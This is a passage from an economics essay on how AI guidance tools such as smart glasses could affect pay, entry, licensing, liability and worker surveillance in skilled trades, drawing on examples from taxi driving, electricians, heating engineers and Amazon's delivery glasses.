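| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs: number | +40% | +249% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs: hourly pay | +12% | +16% |
| Proofreaders: number | −17% | −60% |
| Proofreaders: hourly pay | +22% | +44% |
| Other occupations: number | +42% | +49% |
| Other occupations: hourly pay | +13% | +20% |

From 2000 to 2018, the number of taxi drivers grew about two and a half times, while the number of proofreaders halved. Proofreaders' pay rose by 18%, compared with 6% in other occupations. Taxi drivers' pay rose by nearly 4%, so it fell only 2 or 3% relative to everyone else's. The fall is given as 5% in the slide's heading, but even that is small for an occupation that grew so much.

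Licensing changed along with navigation. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) points out that Uber and similar companies let people carry passengers in their own cars without a taxi permit or chauffeur's licence. The apps also found the passengers, which probably increased demand for rides and helped to hold up pay. The American figures reflect the combined effect of technology, licensing and demand, so they can't show how much each contributed. The pay figures for proofreaders are also hard to interpret, because some of the worst-paid jobs may have disappeared as publishers printed less, which would raise the average even if no proofreader earned more.

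### London's taxi drivers and satellite navigation

London's black cabs are a better comparison for a licensed trade. Their drivers have to pass the Knowledge, a series of exams on the streets and landmarks within six miles of Charing Cross. Candidates learn roughly 25,000 streets, usually over three or four years, and have to recite the best route between two points. They pay for their own training and mostly study while doing another job.

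In *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, Autor (2024) describes this expertise as "stranded" by navigation apps. The drivers still had it, but anyone with a phone could now navigate passably well.

Their licence also kept its legal privileges. Only licensed taxi drivers may pick up passengers who hail them in the street or wait at a rank. Private-hire drivers, who never have to pass the Knowledge, may take only passengers who have booked. This rule protected taxi drivers as long as booking meant phoning an office and waiting. After Uber arrived in 2012, passengers could book a car through an app almost as quickly as they could hail a taxi.

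Transport for London, which licenses both taxi and private-hire drivers, counted about 25,000 taxi drivers in 2014 and about 17,000 a decade later. Over the same period, the number of private-hire drivers rose from roughly 65,000 to more than 100,000. The combined total grew, as in the United States, which hides the decline among drivers who had trained for years. Some taxi drivers would have retired anyway, and the pandemic drove others out, so navigation and booking apps can't explain the whole fall.

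Passengers gained cheaper rides, and tens of thousands of people found work they couldn't have done before. Drivers who qualified shortly before 2012 probably lost the most, because they had put time and money into learning the Knowledge and still had most of their careers ahead in which to earn it back.

A gas engineer's licence could lose value in a similar way. British law would still reserve gas work for registered engineers, but a household that replaced its boiler with a heat pump would no longer have gas heating to repair. Many heat pumps arrive as sealed units, so the installer doesn't need to handle the refrigerant. If AI guidance made heat pumps much cheaper to install, gas engineers could lose customers.

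### How much more work would customers buy?

If AI guidance made repairs cheaper, customers would buy more of them, which could create enough work for both newcomers and qualified people. Economists measure this response as the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the amount people buy for each 1% fall in price.

| Elasticity | Amount of work | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% more | 0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88, or 12% less |
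| 1.25 | 25% more | 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00, or no change |
| 1.5 | 30% more | 0.80 × 1.30 = 1.04, or 4% more |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the trade does more work for less money. At 1.5, it earns 4% more in total but must share that total with newcomers and the AI supplier. If customers' annual spending rises from 100 million to 104 million, the qualified workers are worse off once newcomers and the AI supplier together take more than 4 million.

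Demand for emergency repairs probably has a low elasticity. A family whose boiler has locked out will pay almost any normal price to have it fixed, but a lower price won't lead them to buy more repairs. People put off optional work, such as rewiring a kitchen or adding a bathroom, because of the cost, so a 20% price cut could bring in many new jobs. Guidance might therefore help electricians who fit out kitchens more than heating engineers who answer emergency calls, even if it were equally good for both kinds of work.

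This also limits how far Autor and Thompson's results apply to repairs. Their model assumes that demand for each occupation is elastic, so higher productivity always creates enough new work to keep employment from falling. Where demand is inelastic, removing the expert tasks could lower pay without creating many jobs for the people who can now do the work.

### Shortages of tradespeople

When there is a shortage of engineers, beginners with AI guidance can do some repairs without taking work from anyone. Suppose customers in a town want 110 repairs a week, but its engineers can do only 100. Beginners can do the other ten, and families wait less time for heat. The engineers face a choice between fewer jobs and lower prices only when the beginners do more than ten repairs a week.

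Official figures suggest that shortages are common but don't measure that gap. In the British government's 2022 Employer Skills Survey, employers blamed a lack of skills, qualifications or experience among applicants for 52% of construction vacancies, a higher share than in any other industry. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow by 9% between 2024 and 2034, with about 81,000 openings a year. Most of those openings will come from electricians retiring or changing occupation, and openings that employers fill quickly aren't evidence of a shortage.

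Employers may also report a shortage when they can't find people at the wage they want to pay. Without AI, they might eventually have to offer more, which would attract apprentices. With AI, beginners following its instructions could fill the vacancies at the old wage. Qualified workers would then miss out on a raise rather than lose a job, which is harder to notice and wouldn't appear in layoff figures.

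### Who may do the work

The model's conclusions about entry depend on what the law allows as well as what people can do. In its discussion of Autor and Thompson's framework, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that regulation such as licensing also helps to set the expertise a job requires.

In Texas, a beginner sent out by a contractor to do electrical work with smart glasses needs at least an apprentice licence and must work under a licensed electrician's supervision. The glasses don't meet the supervision requirement, and an apprentice needs 8,000 hours for a journeyman's licence, however many repairs they do correctly. A Texas contractor could use AI to make apprentices more productive, but couldn't lawfully replace journeymen with apprentices.

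England's rules are much looser. It strictly controls gas work, but electricians don't need a state licence to work in people's homes. The building regulations require safe work and an official check on the riskier jobs, such as installing a new circuit or replacing a fuse box. An electrician who belongs to an approved scheme can certify their own work. Anyone else has to notify the local building control body or have a registered certifier inspect the job.

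A beginner guided by AI could lawfully replace a fuse box in England if the work was safe and someone inspected it. Inspection would become the scarce part of the job. If one qualified electrician could check the work of five beginners, a firm would need fewer electricians for installation and more of their time for testing. The electrician would also have to find faults hidden behind finished walls, so a final inspection gives less protection than supervision during the work.

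Research on licensing in general suggests that it raises pay and restricts entry. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared occupations across state borders in 2019 and estimated that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27%. Some of the extra pay could reflect differences in ability that these studies couldn't measure, rather than protection from competition.

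The evidence on quality is less favourable to licensing. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an American website where customers hire people for home improvements. Where licensing was stricter, prices were higher and there was less competition, but customers were no more satisfied. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, however, because customers can tell whether the lights work but not whether a loose connection will eventually overheat.

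Strict licensing rules can even make homes less safe if they lead people to do the work themselves. Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston found in 1981 that accidental electrocutions were more common in states with tighter licensing of electricians. The study is old, and states differ in many other ways. But AI could make the problem worse, because a homeowner who can't find an affordable electrician may now try the job with instructions from a pair of $395 glasses.

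A licensing board could relax its rules without abolishing them by creating a limited licence for guided work, much as Utah already licenses residential electricians after half the hours required for a full licence. Holders might be allowed to replace sockets and light fittings under AI guidance, but not to work on a fuse box. The board would need to test safety skills, such as proving that a circuit is dead, without AI assistance, because the worker's AI glasses could fail during a job.

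### Who pays for a fire

Suppose a beginner follows an instruction from AI glasses to connect a cable to the wrong terminal, and the house burns down. The family would normally claim against the firm it hired, since it has no contract with the AI supplier. In Britain, the firm has to do the work with reasonable care and skill. It can't escape liability by blaming the software, just as it couldn't by blaming an employee. Its insurer would usually pay, but might refuse if the law or the policy required a qualified worker.

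The firm could then try to recover the money from the supplier. Its chances would depend partly on the contract, which often limits a software company's liability to what the customer has paid. A firm that pays 30 a month for the glasses might recover only a few hundred towards the cost of a house. The supplier could also argue that the worker ignored a warning or pointed the camera the wrong way.

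European law is becoming more favourable to victims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so someone injured by a defective AI system can claim against its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Victims still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, which may be difficult when both the instruction and the way a person followed it were partly at fault.

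Even a small risk can cancel the savings. If guidance saves a firm 40 on each job and a fire costs 200,000, then:

extra fire risk that cancels the saving = 40 / 200,000 = 1 in 5,000 jobs

A firm that did 1,000 jobs a year could go five years without a fire and still be losing money on average. Its insurer, which sees claims from hundreds of firms, would probably notice first. Insurers could therefore slow the use of beginners, even where the law permits it, by charging more to cover them or refusing to cover particular jobs. They could also speed it up if they found from their records that guided workers caused fewer fires.

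### Amazon's delivery glasses

Amazon's delivery glasses are an early large-scale example of glasses that could record and time workers as well as instruct them. The company plans to give drivers 5,000 pairs in 2026 and more in 2027 (Garland, 2026, *Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers*). Tom's Guide reports a target of more than 20,000 by the end of 2027, after a pilot in which over 500 drivers made more than 275,000 deliveries in 18 months. That averages about 550 deliveries per driver, and since a driver can make well over a hundred in a day, most can't have used the glasses for long.

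The glasses switch on when the driver parks. They show which packages to take from the van, give walking directions to the door and photograph the delivered package. Amazon presents them mainly as a safety measure, because drivers no longer have to keep looking down at a phone. Hundreds of drivers tested early versions, and one quoted by Amazon said he felt safer. The controller has an emergency button, and later versions may warn of a dog in the yard or a package at the wrong door.

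Amazon also expects the glasses to save up to 30 minutes in a shift of eight to ten hours, according to Inside Retail's *Inside Amazon's plan to hand its drivers smart glasses* (2025). Whether drivers benefit depends on how Amazon uses that time. On a nine-hour route of 180 stops, or three minutes per stop, Amazon could let the driver go home half an hour early or add ten stops.

The objections concern what else the glasses collect. *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report by Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee that the glasses take a picture every few seconds while the driver is on foot, or several thousand in a shift. The pictures go into Wellspring, Amazon's AI system for mapping neighbourhoods, and people at the company review some of them after software has blurred faces and number plates. Amazon wouldn't say how long it keeps the pictures,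 and customers can't opt out.

Viraj Chatterjee, who runs the project, told Lee that "the intent has never been stuff like surveillance". Amazon says that wearing the glasses is voluntary and that it uses the data only to improve deliveries. The glasses have a privacy button, which trainers tell drivers to press on bathroom breaks and near schools. One driver who attended the training still called them "definitely a dystopian move".

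Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), an opinion piece by the former delivery driver C. R. Calabria, explains why drivers might distrust these assurances. Amazon's app already tracks their location and pace. Most vans have four cameras, which record the road, the sides and the driver, and the system sends videos of apparent violations to Amazon and to the contractor that employs the driver. Calabria says it sometimes reports violations that didn't happen. Until now, drivers have left the cameras behind when they got out of the van. Calabria accepts that the glasses will probably make deliveries safer and the packages less annoying to sort.

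Before the glasses existed, the Teamsters (2022), a union that represents many American drivers, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop employers from using navigation software and driver-facing cameras for constant surveillance. It argued that companies use such tools to discourage workers from organising. There is no public evidence that Amazon has used the glasses to discourage organising or to discipline anyone. But future managers could change the company's policy, and thousands of pictures a day would be useful to them if they did.

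Wearing the glasses may also be less voluntary than it appears. Most of these drivers work for small contractors that depend on Amazon for their business. If drivers with glasses finish half an hour sooner and the contractor sets everyone's route by that pace, a driver who refuses to wear them has to work faster to keep up.

A heating firm could learn far more from its engineers' glasses than Amazon learns from a driver's walk to a front door. It could see how long each engineer took to remove a burner, how often they ignored the AI and whether they stopped for lunch. An engineer who spent ten extra minutes checking the flue would look slow, although that check might save a life. The recordings could sometimes help engineers too, by proving that a customer's complaint was false or that a wrong instruction came from the software.

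Managers would have a choice about this, as they did about who could edit a machine tool's program. Before a firm introduces the glasses, a union or works council could ask it to delete recordings after a month unless there has been an accident, and not to use step times for discipline. A boiler manufacturer or insurer could also require recordings from self-employed engineers as a condition of its warranty or cover.

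### Who owns the record of a repair?

Inside Retail reports that Amazon hopes to use data from today's drivers to guide future ones. A driver who learned that number 14 has its entrance round the back could once choose to tell a new colleague, or keep it to herself and be quicker than him. Amazon's glasses can pass it on without either driver deciding to share it. London's taxi drivers, by contrast, kept their own memories private, and mapping companies had to collect the street data themselves.

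Several parties could claim a recording of a repair. The engineer supplied the skill, the firm paid for the visit, the AI supplier stored and processed the recording, and the video shows the customer's home. The law mostly deals with these claims piecemeal. An employer usually owns what employees create as part of their job. Privacy law can give the engineer and the customer rights over images that identify them, but it doesn't give the engineer a right to payment for the method the video shows.

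English law lets people take their general skill and knowledge to another employer, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* in 1986. An engineer who leaves a firm can go on diagnosing boilers. But the firm and the supplier can keep a copy of what the engineer showed the camera. Before firms recorded this work, they lost most of an engineer's knowledge when the engineer left, which gave engineers some power to ask for a raise.

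Without a law on the subject, the contract for the glasses will mostly determine who benefits from the recordings. A small firm that accepts standard terms may let the supplier train a system on its recordings and sell that system to the firm's competitors. Large firms can negotiate and might keep their recordings private. That would protect their advantage but leave everyone else's AI with fewer examples of rare faults to learn from.

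Royalties might do little to compensate engineers whose recorded repairs are used to train a guidance system. Suppose 10,000 people each pay 30 a month for the system, which brings in 3.6 million a year. If 5% of that went to the 500 engineers whose repairs trained it, each would receive 360 a year. An engineer whose yearly pay fell by 2,000 because of the system would still be 1,640 a year worse off. Engineers might do better to bargain over pay, job security or control of the system before recording starts, since a supplier needs them less once it has the videos.

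### Who gains and who loses

Automation can remove the expertise a job requires but leave people doing the job, as in ride-hailing. Autor contrasts this with collaboration, in which AI takes over the supporting tasks and leaves the expert work to people, as in accounting. Either could happen in a trade. Licensing adds another possibility, in which AI can do the expert work but the law still requires an expert.

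| | AI finds faults, and beginners may do the repair | AI finds faults, but only licensed workers may do the repair | AI does the paperwork, and workers find the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Start sooner, in a job that pays less than it used to | Still have to train for years, and may learn less | Have fewer simple tasks to start with, but earn more once qualified |
| Qualified workers | Lose pay unless demand grows a lot | Keep most of their pay and finish jobs faster | Earn more |
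| Employers | Save on wages until competitors do the same | Get more jobs from each engineer | Get more jobs from each engineer, but have to pay more to keep them |
| Customers | Pay less, with more risk where mistakes are hard to see | Wait less, but save little | Wait less, and save if firms pass on the lower costs |
| AI suppliers | Gain most, because they replace expensive skill | Sell a useful aid to fewer people | Sell office software |

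A trade may also move from one column to another. Autor and Thompson describe how inventory systems took over much of the thinking in Amazon's warehouse jobs. One worker said in 2013, "we don't think for ourselves". The company now plans to have robots do more of the physical work, which could leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. If the same happened in repair work, the higher pay would probably go to people who could maintain the robots, and a heating engineer who had spent ten years following instructions might not be able to.

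Employers may keep less of the gain than they expect. If every heating firm in a town buys the same glasses and hires the same beginners, competition will push them to pass most of the saving to customers. A dominant AI supplier could take most of the saving instead. Suppose guidance cuts the cost of a job by 20. A supplier with no serious rival could charge 15, leaving 5 for the firm, its workers and the customer to divide. With several good suppliers, the price would fall towards what the software costs to run, and a firm would be much better placed to get that lower price if it could move its repair records to another supplier.
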